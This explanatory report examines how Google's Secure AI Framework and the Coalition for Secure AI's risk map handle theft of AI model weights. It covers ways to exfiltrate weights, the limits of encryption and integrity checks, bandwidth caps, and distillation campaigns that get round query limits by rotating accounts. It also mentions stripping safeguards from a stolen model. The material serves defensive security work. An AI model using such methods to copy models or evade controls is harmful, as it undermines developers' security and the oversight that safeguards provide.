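# Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and the theft of AI models

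## What SAIF is and how its six elements bear on model weights

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is voluntary guidance for organizations that develop AI models or build products with them. Google published it in June 2023 and later added a map of AI risks, a self-assessment questionnaire and advice on AI agents, which are systems that use a model to act on a user's behalf. The guidance covers risks including corrupted training data, leaked user records and theft of the model itself, which Google calls model exfiltration.

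### Weights, and how someone could take them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a page of definitions, describes a model as a pairing of code and weights. The model code defines the architecture, including the number and types of layers. Framework code carries out each layer's computation during training and use. It usually ships separately, and the common frameworks are in many cases open source, according to *SAIF in the real world*, Chuvakin and Stone's guide from Google Cloud's security office. A thief who has the weights and the matching model code can therefore install the framework and, with suitable hardware, run the model outside the owner's control. The owner bears the whole cost of training it.

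Anyone who holds a copy of a model can also change it. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) gives the example of a student who finds an essay-grading model that its developers forgot to lock down. The student trains it for a few more rounds so that it gives the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". The student tampers with the model in place, but a thief could retrain a stolen copy in the same way. A copy also helps an attacker attack the original. Fabian and Crisp describe an attack that uses a model's internals to work out how to alter a photograph so that the model doesn't recognise it. Without the model, the attacker has to practise on a substitute and try several alterations until one works.

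Google's *Risks*, the catalogue that accompanies the map, describes several ways to steal a model. An outsider could break into a cloud environment and copy the model file, whose size Google considers "fairly modest" and no great obstacle. An insider, or an outsider who has hijacked a privileged employee's account, could take it from the environments where a company develops, builds, deploys or runs it. If the model runs on a phone or another device, the attacker may already have the hardware. Developers usually have several copies to protect because they save checkpoints during training, upload the finished model to a repository and load it onto the machines that serve users. Google separately lists model reverse engineering, in which someone queries a model and trains an imitation on its answers without taking any files.

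Google's publications differ on how much protection weights need beyond what an organization gives its other AI assets. SAIF lists theft as one of 15 risks, and Google's *SAIF Map* contrasts the framework's breadth with approaches that "focus primarily on the model". Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, says in its Frontier Safety Framework that the most capable models need graded defenses of their own, with each grade defined by how capable an attacker it should stop. The protection needed largely depends on who is likely to steal the weights. Fabian and Crisp expect most attacks on real AI systems to be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. Ordinary controls, well applied, should stop many of those, but they are less effective against a state intelligence service that wants a particular model's weights.

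### The 2023 announcement and the implementation guide

Two Google security executives, Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, announced SAIF on 8 June 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models*, 2023). In the announcement, Google calls SAIF a "conceptual framework" and lists four examples of risks specific to AI. "Stealing the model" comes first, ahead of poisoned training data, prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into a model's input) and the extraction of confidential training data. Google gives no reason for the order, so it may not be a ranking. Google does not mention theft again in the announcement, even when describing the six elements.

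Google's *Why SAIF?* keeps the same order, with "model exfiltration" first. It describes SAIF as "an externalization of Google's own internal framework" for securing the AI the company builds and uses. Google also calls SAIF a distillation of lessons learned, which suggests that the public text is less detailed than the company's internal rules. Techzine's *Google’s Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* remarked that a lot of the advice was familiar from conventional software development. Google itself presents SAIF as an adaptation of established practice.

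Google also issued an implementation guide. Google's *Secure AI Framework Approach* sets out four steps:

1. Understand the use, meaning the business problem and the data the model needs.
2. Assemble a team that goes beyond security staff to include lawyers, data scientists and the owners of the business case.
3. Give everyone a primer on how AI models work.
4. Apply the six elements.

In the first step, Google notes that using another company's pre-built model has different security implications from training one's own. This matters for theft because a firm using another company's model has weights to protect if it downloads the model, but not if it only accesses the model over the internet.

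### The six elements, applied to stored weights

Google calls the elements "levers" and says organizations need not apply them in chronological order. It seldom mentions weights when describing them, so readers must infer much of how the elements bear on theft.

The first element is to expand strong security foundations to AI by carrying over existing protections and adapting them where AI differs. The guide addresses theft most directly here. Google writes that encryption can keep unauthorized people out by restricting the keys to certain roles, and that it "may also need to be used" to protect models and their data from theft or tampering, which leaves the decision to the organization. Google also wants organizations to identify and secure their supply chain assets, code and training data, and to watch for unauthorized access. That list does not mention weights by name, but Chuvakin and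 Stone advise developers to limit access to raw models and weights.

The guide does not go into the limits of encryption. A server normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, so an intruder with enough access to that server can get around the encryption. An employee whose role includes access to the key can do the same. The security of stored weights therefore depends at least as much on how many people and machines can use the key as on the encryption itself.

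The second element extends detection and response to AI. Google's main example is monitoring the inputs and outputs of a generative model. This could expose someone who is using the model's answers to imitate it, but it would miss someone who copies the file from storage, because they never send a prompt. Chuvakin and Stone come closer to addressing this when they recommend logging all access to the model and training detectors on the logs to spot unusual activity. An alarm on large outbound transfers from the machines that hold weights would be a natural addition, though Google does not propose one here. The guide also tells organizations to prepare for AI-specific incidents, and its examples are malicious content, privacy violations, bias and general abuse. Theft would need a separate plan. A company cannot recall a copied file the way it can revoke a stolen password, so most of the value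 lies in catching the copying while it is under way.

The third element is automated defenses, where Google wants organizations to use AI to respond to threats faster and at larger scale. The guide mentions encryption, access control and auditing, which AI can augment, and newer technologies for "model protection" that it does not name. For weights, this might mean software that suspends an account as soon as it starts reading checkpoints in bulk. Google also wants humans to stay involved in important decisions, such as what counts as a threat and how to respond, because AI systems make mistakes. These two pieces of advice can conflict, because if the weights are easy to move, the copying may be over before an analyst opens the alert. An organization would have to decide beforehand which steps the software may take alone.

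The fourth element is to apply the same platform-level controls across the organization. Google's reasons are mostly about cost and efficiency. Overlapping tools and frameworks add complexity, so the guide recommends standardizing on a few. A stronger reason for weights, which Google does not give, is that a thief needs only one copy. Strict controls on the production servers achieve little if a research team stores last month's checkpoint under looser rules. Chuvakin and Stone warn of a similar lapse with training data, where a company accidentally makes a private storage bucket public.

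The fifth element is to adapt controls through constant testing and feedback, mainly by using red teams, groups of friendly hackers who play the attacker. The guide lists prompt injection, data poisoning and evasion among the attacks to keep up with but omits theft. Fabian and Crisp, writing a month after the launch, include exfiltration among the six attack types they consider most relevant for Google's AI red team. They also say that Google's red teams imitate adversaries ranging from nation states to individual criminals and malicious insiders. None of SAIF's six elements, however, ties a particular defense to a particular class of attacker. A red-team exercise for weights would presumably have someone with an ordinary researcher's access try to carry a checkpoint out of the building or off the network. The findings would then be used to improve the access rules and alarms, as the guide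 recommends for red-team findings in general.

The sixth element places AI risks in the context of the surrounding business. The guide asks for an inventory of all AI models in use, with a risk profile for each based on its use, the sensitivity of its data and how responsibility is divided with outside suppliers. All other protections depend on this inventory, because an organization can't guard a copy of a model it doesn't know about. The guide also asks organizations to match use cases to risk tolerances, and says that systems in healthcare or finance will likely need heavier security than those in marketing or customer service. This is the closest the 2023 documents come to grading security needs.

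That scale measures harm to the people a system affects, which suits many of SAIF's risks but is a poor guide to the risk of theft. A very capable model that writes advertising copy would rank low on it, but its weights would be worth as much to a thief as if the model read medical scans. An organization could correct for this by recording in the inventory what each model can do as well as what it is for, though Google's guide does not include this step.

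### Standing and timeline

SAIF is voluntary. In the 2023 documents, Google tells organizations to judge controls by whether they lower the risk and suit the intended use, but sets no threshold for what is enough. The later questionnaire similarly produces a list of risks and suggested remedies for the organization's own use. Google Cloud reproduces some of its questions, including whether an organization has a complete inventory of its models and "robust access controls" against unauthorized reading or copying.

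No certification against SAIF appears to exist as of December 2026. Google Cloud's AI management system is certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Google called consistent with SAIF in 2023. That certificate confirms that an outside body has checked how Google Cloud manages AI risk, but it does not establish that its weights are safe from a given attacker.

The main SAIF publications run as follows:

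- 8 June 2023: Google announces the framework and its six elements.
- 24 October 2024: Adkins and Venables (2024), in *SAIF Risk Assessment*, open the saif.google website, with the questionnaire and an interactive Risk Map.
- 6 October 2025: Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, introduce SAIF 2.0, which adds guidance on agents, and note that Google is donating the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body.
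- 8 December 2025: Curry and Chuvakin (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, release a technical paper of the same name that matches each SAIF control to Google Cloud products.
- 16 January 2026: Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for security chiefs, summarize that paper. This seems to be the latest dated addition.

Theft gets little attention in several of the later publications, though Google still names it first among its examples of AI risks on the saif.google website. Adkins and Venables illustrate the questionnaire's results with data poisoning, prompt injection and tampering with a model's source. Google's *Focus on Agents* covers two risks, the disclosure of sensitive data and unintended actions, and adds nothing specific on weights, although an agent with broad access to a developer's computer could presumably leak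 a checkpoint as easily as source code. In the January 2026 newsletter, Curry and Chuvakin go further, recommending in a discussion of personal information in training data that organizations "shift focus from protecting the model to sanitizing the supply chain". This is hardly advice to leave weights unguarded, and their December post had recommended a hardened environment to help protect model weights from exfiltration. But the newsletter's three headline recommendations concern data, prompts and agents' permissions, and none covers keeping the weights from being copied.

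## How Google's risk map defines model theft and what it prescribes

Google covers model theft most fully in the SAIF Risk Map, which charts the components of an AI system, the risks to each and the controls for those risks. In the map's catalogue of risks, Google compares stealing a model to stealing code, so it advises companies to protect their AI files with the security practices they already use for their software.

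There is a strong case for this approach. Weights are files, so a thief has to get into an account or machine that can read them and then copy them elsewhere. Thieves steal source code and customer records the same way, and companies have spent decades learning to stop them by limiting permissions, patching software and monitoring access. A security team can apply these measures to model files now, without waiting for new research. Specialised defenses would be of little use to a company that lacks basic security, such as one whose administrators reuse their passwords.

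Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built defenses specifically for model weights, and its account partly supports Google's position. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic describes some of its more than 100 new controls and says many follow the established practice of other security-conscious organizations. It singles out one exception, a limit on outbound traffic, which it considers more experimental.

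### Where weights sit on the map

The map has four areas. The data area covers the sources, filtering and final selection of training data. The infrastructure area covers code, training, storage and serving (running a finished model for users). The model area covers the model itself and the handling of its inputs and outputs. The application area covers the product and any agents it uses.

Google introduces weights under data, because a model learns them from its training data, and also counts them as part of the model, rather than giving them a component of their own. The weight files are in infrastructure, mainly in storage (including checkpoints saved during training) and serving. As a first step, Google recommends traditional security for the physical environments used for training, storage and serving: host and network security, authentication and authorization for all access, and attention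 to the software supply chain.

### The Model Exfiltration entry

Google defines model exfiltration as "unauthorized appropriation of an AI model" to replicate what it does or to extract intellectual property. Because the appropriation must be unauthorized, the definition covers an employee who is allowed to use a model at work but takes a copy home, and excludes someone who downloads a model that its developer has chosen to publish.

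Google lists harms to intellectual property, security and privacy, but does not explain them. The privacy harm is probably the least obvious. Models can memorise names and addresses from their training data, and a thief can search a stolen copy for them without the owner's filters on its answers. Google does not mention that a thief could also use the model to harm other people, for example by removing its safeguards and using it to write malware. Stolen source code rarely poses a similar danger, so the comparison with code is weakest for the most capable models.

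Google's entry on model theft covers attackers ranging from cloud intruders and insiders to people who hold a device with the model on it, and does not rank them by skill or resources. The comparison with conventional security is weakest for people who hold the device, because a company can restrict access to its own servers but not to a phone it has sold. Secure hardware may slow down an attacker who owns the phone, but a developer that can't risk having a model stolen would do better to keep it off customers' devices.

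Google's one real example is Llama, a language model that Meta offered to people who passed a licence review. The model leaked online, where anyone could get it without the review. Google does not explain how it leaked. Meta was already giving copies to outsiders, so stricter controls on its own storage could not have stopped a recipient from passing one on.

The guided tour in Google's *SAIF Risk Map* follows each risk through three stages. "Introduced" marks the components where systems, processes or people could let the risk in, "exposed" marks where someone could recognise or encounter it, and "mitigated" marks where the organization can act. For model exfiltration, all three stages involve the storage and serving systems. The risk is introduced when either system lacks adequate security, exposed when attackers exploit the weaknesses to take code or weights, and mitigated when the organization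 hardens both systems.

Data poisoning follows a longer path than theft, because someone can tamper with data before a company collects it, and the damage may first appear in the finished model's answers. Theft doesn't change the model's answers, so any evidence of it will be in storage and network logs.

### The controls, and how to set them in Google Cloud

Google's *Controls*, the companion list of remedies, explicitly links three controls to model exfiltration: inventory management, access controls and secure-by-default tooling. Model creators are responsible for all three, and so are model consumers that store models themselves. Google describes each control in one sentence and mentions no products.

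The technical paper that Google Cloud released in December 2025 gives more concrete settings. Tom Curry and Devon Beanish wrote it for customers who use Google's models or train and fine-tune their own, so it does not describe how Google guards the weights of Gemini, its main family of models.

**Inventory management** means tracking all data, code, models and transformation tools. Curry and Beanish suggest a registry that records each model's versions and whether they are in use, and an asset inventory that keeps up to 35 days of history. That history could help an investigator find a storage bucket created last week, but not one created and deleted three months ago.

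**Access controls** should minimize internal access to models and weights, both in storage and in production. Google Cloud encrypts stored files by default, but customers have to arrange the rest:

- Least privilege gives each account only the permissions it needs, so that a hijacked account can do less.
- A service perimeter blocks data from moving to services outside it. Curry and Beanish recommend this against malicious insiders and compromised machines that try to exfiltrate a model.
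- Confidential Computing keeps data and models encrypted in memory while a job runs, including on some Nvidia chips. Cloud administrators and the host's own software can't read them, although an attacker who has taken over the program that runs the model presumably still could.

**Secure-by-default tooling** means frameworks, libraries, systems and hardware that protect AI assets without special configuration. It matters because attackers can break in through AI software. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a group called TeamPCP that targeted AI environments and software dependencies. The report classifies these attacks using SAIF's risk names, and describes attempts to move from compromised AI software into the wider network for purposes such as ransomware and extortion. It does not say that the attackers were after model weights,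 but an intruder seeking weights could take the same route.

Two of Google Cloud's defaults do little to stop theft. The firewall blocks most incoming traffic but allows all outgoing traffic. Data access logging is optional, so an account with valid permissions might read a weights file without leaving a record. Curry and Beanish advise customers to block all outgoing traffic except what they need. But this advice appears under application access management, which Google maps to reverse engineering and denial of service, so a reader who looked up only the three theft controls would miss it.

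Google also lists four assurance controls that apply to every risk on the map: red teaming, vulnerability management, threat detection and incident response. For red teaming, Curry and Beanish note that customers can hire Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, to try to exfiltrate a particular model. For incident response, they suggest automated playbooks that isolate a compromised machine or revoke a user's credentials, which could stop someone while they are copying a model.

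### Why integrity checks do not stop copying

Google is inconsistent about whether a fourth control, integrity management, applies to model exfiltration. The *Risk Self Assessment*, the questionnaire on the SAIF website, includes it among the remedies, but Google's list of controls maps it only to data poisoning and model source tampering.

The list of controls seems more accurate. A typical integrity check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Altering even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the owner can detect the change. Copying the file leaves the original's fingerprint the same, so the check doesn't detect theft. The copy also has the same fingerprint, so a thief could use a published one to confirm that the download was complete. Digital signatures don't detect copying either.

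Some integrity measures help against theft indirectly. Curry and Beanish describe a setting that lets only signed and scanned software packages run, which makes it harder to plant a program that sends weights out. They also recommend object versioning, which keeps the old version of a file whenever someone changes or deletes it. This is useful after tampering, but it may make theft easier by leaving more copies of a model to find.

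### A company answers the three theft questions

Suppose an insurer downloads a public model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), fine-tunes it on letters from claimants and runs it on rented cloud servers. The insurer has both of SAIF's roles because it trains and uses the model. Google links three of the questionnaire's questions to model exfiltration.

The first question is whether the insurer has a complete inventory of its models, datasets and related files. It does not, because the registry lists the version in use but not the five checkpoints in a data scientist's storage bucket or the copy on a test server. The insurer should delete the copies it does not need and register the rest.

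Google then asks whether the insurer has "robust access controls" that minimize, detect and prevent unauthorized reading or copying. The insurer has to answer no again. All 60 engineers can read the bucket and nobody has turned on data access logs, so it could neither prevent nor detect a copy. It could restrict the bucket to the three people who maintain the model and the account that serves it, turn on the logs and put a service perimeter around the project.

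The last question is whether the insurer analyzes its frameworks, libraries, systems and hardware for vulnerabilities and protects against them. The insurer scans its software weekly and patches it promptly, so it can answer yes.

Because the insurer answered no twice, its results would presumably list model exfiltration as a relevant risk, along with the suggested controls, which is useful for perhaps an hour's work. A theft would mainly harm claimants' privacy, because anyone can already download the original model, but the fine-tuned version may have memorised their letters.

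The questionnaire is less informative about how good the protections are. Google does not define "robust", and it does not ask who might want the model or how quickly the company would notice a large transfer. A leading AI developer could give the same three answers as the insurer and get the same advice on theft. Google presents the exercise as a way to start conversations, "for informational purposes only", and tells users to consult a security professional.

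### Whether a model's size protects it

Simple arithmetic can test Google's claim that a model's size is "not a major obstacle" to theft. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 65 billion parameters takes up 130 gigabytes. The time needed to copy it depends on the speed of the connection:

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits each | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
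|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 2 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

Google is right at 1 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed for a cloud server, because a thief could take even the trillion-parameter model overnight. But the owner can make size an obstacle by restricting the connection. At 10 Mbit/s, the same theft would take more than two weeks, which gives the owner's security team a fair chance of noticing.

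In May 2025, Anthropic described "preliminary" controls on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic calls a model's combined weights "substantial in size", so limiting the speed makes them slow to copy out. It expects the limits to eventually be low enough that a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Setting the limits also required Anthropic to work out how data normally leaves its systems, which it says has improved its detection and response.

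The most important weakness of such a cap is that the delay does little good if nobody is monitoring for theft. A thief could also compress the weights to four bits per parameter, with some loss of quality, and cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to less than five. An insider could carry the files out on a portable drive. The cap also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A service that sends its customers a terabyte of data a day needs an average of about 93 Mbit/s, nearly ten times the cap in the table, so it could not use that cap unless it separated customer traffic from the machines that store the weights.

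None of the three SAIF theft controls limits transfer speed. The firewall rule and the service perimeter in the Google Cloud paper restrict where data may go, but neither slows a transfer to a permitted destination. For the insurer's 16-gigabyte model, restricting destinations is probably more useful than capping speed, since even a strict cap would delay the theft by only a few hours. A developer with a trillion-parameter model has good reason to restrict both destinations and speed.

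### Copying a model through its answers

Limits on file transfers do not prevent what Google calls model reverse engineering, in which someone trains an imitation on a model's answers. Developers call this distillation, and it has legitimate uses when the owner of the original model agrees.

In the tour, Google says attackers use a model's responses to "reverse engineer its weights", which is misleading for distillation. Distillation produces new weights that give similar answers, usually over a narrower range of tasks, without recovering the original weights.

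Google's example is Alpaca 7B, which a Stanford University team made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses from an OpenAI model. Alpaca shows that an imitation may need little data, but the team started from weights that Meta had already trained. Alpaca copied a style of answering more than it recreated a whole model.

Google's remedy is to limit how many requests a user can make. At 1,000 requests a day, one account would need 52 days to collect as many examples as Alpaca used, but 52 accounts could collect them in one day. In its May threat report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers using automated systems to register accounts and cycle through them to get around usage limits. The group is describing misuse of AI services in general, but the technique would work equally well for distillation.

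The February edition of the same tracker directly addresses distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarizes before users see it. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. In 2025, Google saw frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers, but no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracks.

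That last finding partly supports SAIF's emphasis on ordinary threats, but it covers only groups Google tracks and attacks it noticed. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google is assessing threats to its own products, and calls Google's description of the practice as intellectual property theft "somewhat loaded".

Later reports suggest a larger problem. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies said in September that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In a discussion of the February findings, Google Cloud predicted that such attacks would spread beyond the leading developers as other organizations open their models to customers and the public.

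SAIF makes model consumers alone responsible for preventing reverse engineering, because the excessive querying happens in the application. This makes sense for a company that runs its own chatbot, but such a company sees only its own users. The provider of the underlying model can compare requests from all its customers and change what the model reveals. Google Threat Intelligence Group accordingly tells organizations that provide models as a service to monitor for extraction, and says that Google's own defenses can make an imitation model perform worse. Many such providers are what SAIF calls model creators, and the map gives them no role in preventing reverse engineering.

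Stricter defenses at some providers seem to move at least some of the copying to others. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites people with direct knowledge who say that Chinese developers are turning to Gemini for distillation after Anthropic and OpenAI acted against similar attempts.

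## What the Coalition for Secure AI changed in the risk map

In September 2025, Google donated the data from its risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project whose members include Google and several of its competitors. CoSAI has since more than doubled the number of risks in the map and linked two more controls to model theft.

### Members, workstreams and scope

OASIS Open (2024), the standards body that hosts the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), announced the coalition at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024. The founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal. Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz were also founding sponsors. Adkins and Venables (2024) write in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent the previous year assembling the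 group.

By spring 2026 the coalition had more than 45 partner organizations, according to *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026). Srinivasan and Rao, from Anthropic and IBM, co-chair CoSAI's technical steering committee. Meta has also joined as a premier sponsor. Sponsors fund the project, but anyone can contribute to the technical work for free.

That work has four workstreams:

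- Supply chain security examines where models, data and code come from and who has handled them.
- Preparing defenders helps security teams decide what to invest in as AI changes both attacks and defenses.
- Risk governance develops a list of risks and controls, with checklists for assessing them.
- Secure design for AI agents joined the original three after the launch.

The risk map provides a common vocabulary for all four. No workstream is dedicated to preventing the theft of weights.

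In its charter, CoSAI (2024) limits the project to security risks specific to AI and gives "stealing the model" as the first example. The charter excludes misinformation, bias, hateful content and the generation of malware or phishing messages. So if someone steals a model and uses it to write malware, only the theft clearly falls within CoSAI's remit.

CoSAI also lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, among the groups whose work it does not want to duplicate. That may be one reason it has not written separate rules for such models, though it does not say so.

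### The donation and the argument about overemphasis

The charter described SAIF as separate from the coalition but left Google free to contribute it. Google did so on 16 September 2025. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) illustrates SAIF's uses with data poisoning, prompt injection and model source tampering, but does not mention theft.

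In the map's documentation, CoSAI explains that the industry needed the map partly because people paid too much attention to the model itself and to "model-centric threats", such as prompt injection and model theft. CoSAI argues that this often hid risks to data pipelines, infrastructure and deployment. The argument probably came from Google, since the same passage contains the words "We created the Securing AI Framework".

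CoSAI offers no figures on how companies divide their attention, but two attacks that Srinivasan and Rao describe support its view. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that connected the Drift chatbot to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Over ten days, they queried the accounts of more than 700 organizations and searched the results for passwords and cloud access keys. Nobody noticed, because the requests looked like Drift's normal traffic. The attackers did not need access to a model, but a stolen cloud key could open the storage bucket that holds a company's weights.

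The other attack, nullifAI, used two malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each ran the attacker's code as soon as someone loaded the file. A researcher who loaded one on a machine with access to checkpoints could have exposed those checkpoints too. A company that focuses only on guarding its own model files could easily miss both routes.

These examples are a weaker argument for paying less attention to theft. The map places theft in the storage and serving systems, and CoSAI groups it with infrastructure risks in the map's metadata. Protecting weights therefore largely means securing the infrastructure that CoSAI considers neglected. Prompt injection fits the "model-centric" label better, because it exploits the way a model processes text.

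Three months before the donation, CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) similarly criticized SAIF and two other frameworks for typically focusing on deployed models and giving too little attention to how developers produce them. Two of the paper's three editors worked at Google.

CoSAI considered showing the model separately in training, storage and production, but placed a single model at the center of the map to emphasize its links to the surrounding infrastructure. This simplifies the diagram but also makes theft harder to picture, because the map does not show how many copies of the model a company has to protect.

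### How the theft entry differs from Google's

The June 2026 version of CoSAI's control list contains 35 controls and names 36 risks. Of the 21 risks added to Google's original 15, about half concern agents and their tools. Five controls are specifically linked to model exfiltration, and seven general ones, such as threat detection and red teaming, apply to every risk.

| | Google's map | CoSAI's map, June 2026 |
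|---|---|---|
| Controls linked to theft | Inventory management, access controls, secure-by-default tooling | The same three, plus integrity management and isolated and confidential computing |
| Hardware side channels | No separate risk | A separate risk |
| Who restricts queries to prevent imitation | Model consumers | Platform providers, companies that serve models, application developers |

**Isolated and confidential computing** is probably the most useful addition for theft. Google Cloud already recommended confidential computing to its customers, but Google's map did not link it to theft. It protects the weights after a server has decrypted them, when ordinary encryption no longer does. A typical setup works like this:

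1. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate system.
2. When the server starts, its hardware produces a signed record of the software loaded into a protected area, called a trusted execution environment.
3. The owner's key system checks the record and releases the key only if the software is an approved version.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected area, where the rest of the machine cannot read them.

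An insider who can approve software for this setup could approve a version that writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk, so the owner should require at least two people to agree to any change.

CoSAI's control also covers physically isolated computers and monitoring for leaks between customers who share hardware. CoSAI applies the control to training and serving systems but not to storage, so stored checkpoints still depend on ordinary encryption and access controls. It doesn't list model providers among those responsible for the control, although a developer that rents computers for training is in a good position to insist on protected hardware.

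**Hardware side channels** leak information through a machine's behavior, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. An attacker whose code runs on the same chip as the model might learn something about it without opening a file. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, treats side channels in *4. Runtime conventional security threats* as part of stealing a model from a live system, but notes that these attackers may obtain only specific details. CoSAI lists side channels separately from model theft, which makes sense for such partial leaks. The split loses little because confidential computing, access controls and secure tooling appear under both risks.

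CoSAI now clearly lists **integrity management** as a control against theft, which resolves the inconsistency between Google's questionnaire and its list of controls. It gives no reason for this. Copying a file does not alter it, so the control can only help indirectly, for example by stopping an intruder from planting code in the system that serves the model.

CoSAI's treatment of imitation is a clearer improvement. Google made model consumers alone responsible for limiting excessive queries. CoSAI extends this responsibility to platform providers and companies that serve models, so a company that trains a model and serves it to customers now has a role in preventing imitation. CoSAI also adds usage quotas and anomaly detection.

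### How the metadata classifies theft

In November 2025, CoSAI (2025) published metadata for Google's original 15 risks. For each risk, it lists the harm caused, when the risk arises, what access an attacker needs and the corresponding entries in other security catalogs.

CoSAI lists the impact of model exfiltration as confidentiality and privacy. It applies its safety category, defined as preventing physical harm or dangerous outcomes, to data poisoning and prompt injection but not to theft. CoSAI says it assigns impacts by the "primary harm" of a successful attack, and the immediate harm of theft is the loss of a secret. But prompt injection is also dangerous mainly because of what the system does next, and CoSAI still gives it a safety impact. The classification suits a model that an insurer uses for claims, but for a model that could help someone build a weapon, it would omit the main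 danger.

CoSAI assigns theft to the deployment and runtime stages, although Google's entry also mentions the environments where a company develops and builds its models. The omission is a practical problem because developers save checkpoints throughout training, and a team that filtered the metadata for training risks would not find theft. The control list is more complete, since it also applies access controls to the training and evaluation systems.

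For attacker access, CoSAI lists outsiders, people with elevated privileges, and infrastructure providers such as cloud companies. It leaves out physical access, though Google's entry covers attackers who have a device with the model on it. The categories describe an attacker's position rather than their ability. A disgruntled engineer working alone and one recruited by an intelligence service both count as privileged, but the second may have far better tools and more help.

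CoSAI uses the same field to show which attackers each control should stop. In the June 2026 list, the field was still blank for three of the five theft controls (access controls, inventory management and confidential computing). Several newer controls for agents had complete entries.

The metadata also blurs Google's distinction between stealing files and imitating a model. CoSAI matches model exfiltration to three entries in MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems: exfiltration, intellectual property theft and the extraction of a model through queries, which Google calls reverse engineering. A company that relied on the match might mistakenly count a limit on queries as protection against file theft. OWASP adds to the confusion by using "model exfiltration" for stealing a model through normal use and treating a break-in to take the parameters as a separate attack. The industry still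 lacks the common language for model theft that CoSAI wants the map to provide.

These gaps may be oversights. CoSAI describes the mappings as a "best-effort" first version that involved subjective judgments, and says the organizations behind the other catalogs have not endorsed them.

### Stolen weights in the coalition's papers

Although CoSAI's supply chain paper says weights embody a system's "intelligence", its threat tables list tampering with weights but not theft. Some of the advice helps against both. CoSAI recommends strict limits on access to stored models and warns that a badly configured cloud system could expose a model's parameters.

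The paper also makes the stronger claim that signing a model prevents "tampering and IP theft". Signing usually starts with a manifest that lists the hash of every file in the model. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the developer's public key. If someone has changed a file, the check fails.

Signing protects well against tampering, but a thief can ignore the signature and run the model. A signed manifest might later help the owner show that a leaked copy is theirs, provided the files are unchanged. A small amount of further training would change the hashes, so the copy would no longer match the manifest. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published three months after the supply chain paper, states the more modest aim of providing a verifiable record of where a model came from and how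 it has changed. Srinivasan and Rao add that a malicious publisher can sign a malicious model.

The coalition's advice for security teams mostly concerns imitation. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) tells them to watch for automated scraping and unusual response times, and suggests that red teams try to extract a model by querying it. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) introduces a guide to incident response and lists model theft among the threats that traditional plans do not handle well. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), a summary of that guide, mentions "model extraction attempts".

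The distinction matters in an emergency because throttling a suspicious customer's access can stop them from collecting more answers, but it won't stop someone from downloading the weights from storage. In that case the security team needs to cut off the account and the network connection, then use storage logs to work out which files were taken. These are standard steps after any data breach, which supports Google's view that much of conventional security also applies to AI.

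### Evidence of adoption

Public evidence that companies use the coalition's work is thin, and most of it concerns model signing. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, describes its model-signing format as ready for adoption, but in spring 2026 Srinivasan and Rao reported that only Nvidia's NGC catalog and IBM's Granite models came with such signatures. Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, which both host downloadable models, did not require them. Nearly 45 percent of models still used pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when loaded.

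The map has attracted modest interest. By July 2026, CoSAI's GitHub repository for it had 92 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and 35 forks, or copies made for further work. The repository for agent security had 120 stars. These numbers are a poor measure of use because a company can download the map without leaving a public trace. Coalition membership is not a much better measure, because a company can join without adopting the coalition's controls. No member appears to have published an account of using the map to protect its own model weights.

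## The case for graded protection of frontier weights, and where it parts from SAIF

In SAIF and the CoSAI map, model theft is one security risk among many. Google's own AI laboratory and the research organization RAND go further, arguing that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, should get stronger protection as the models become more capable.

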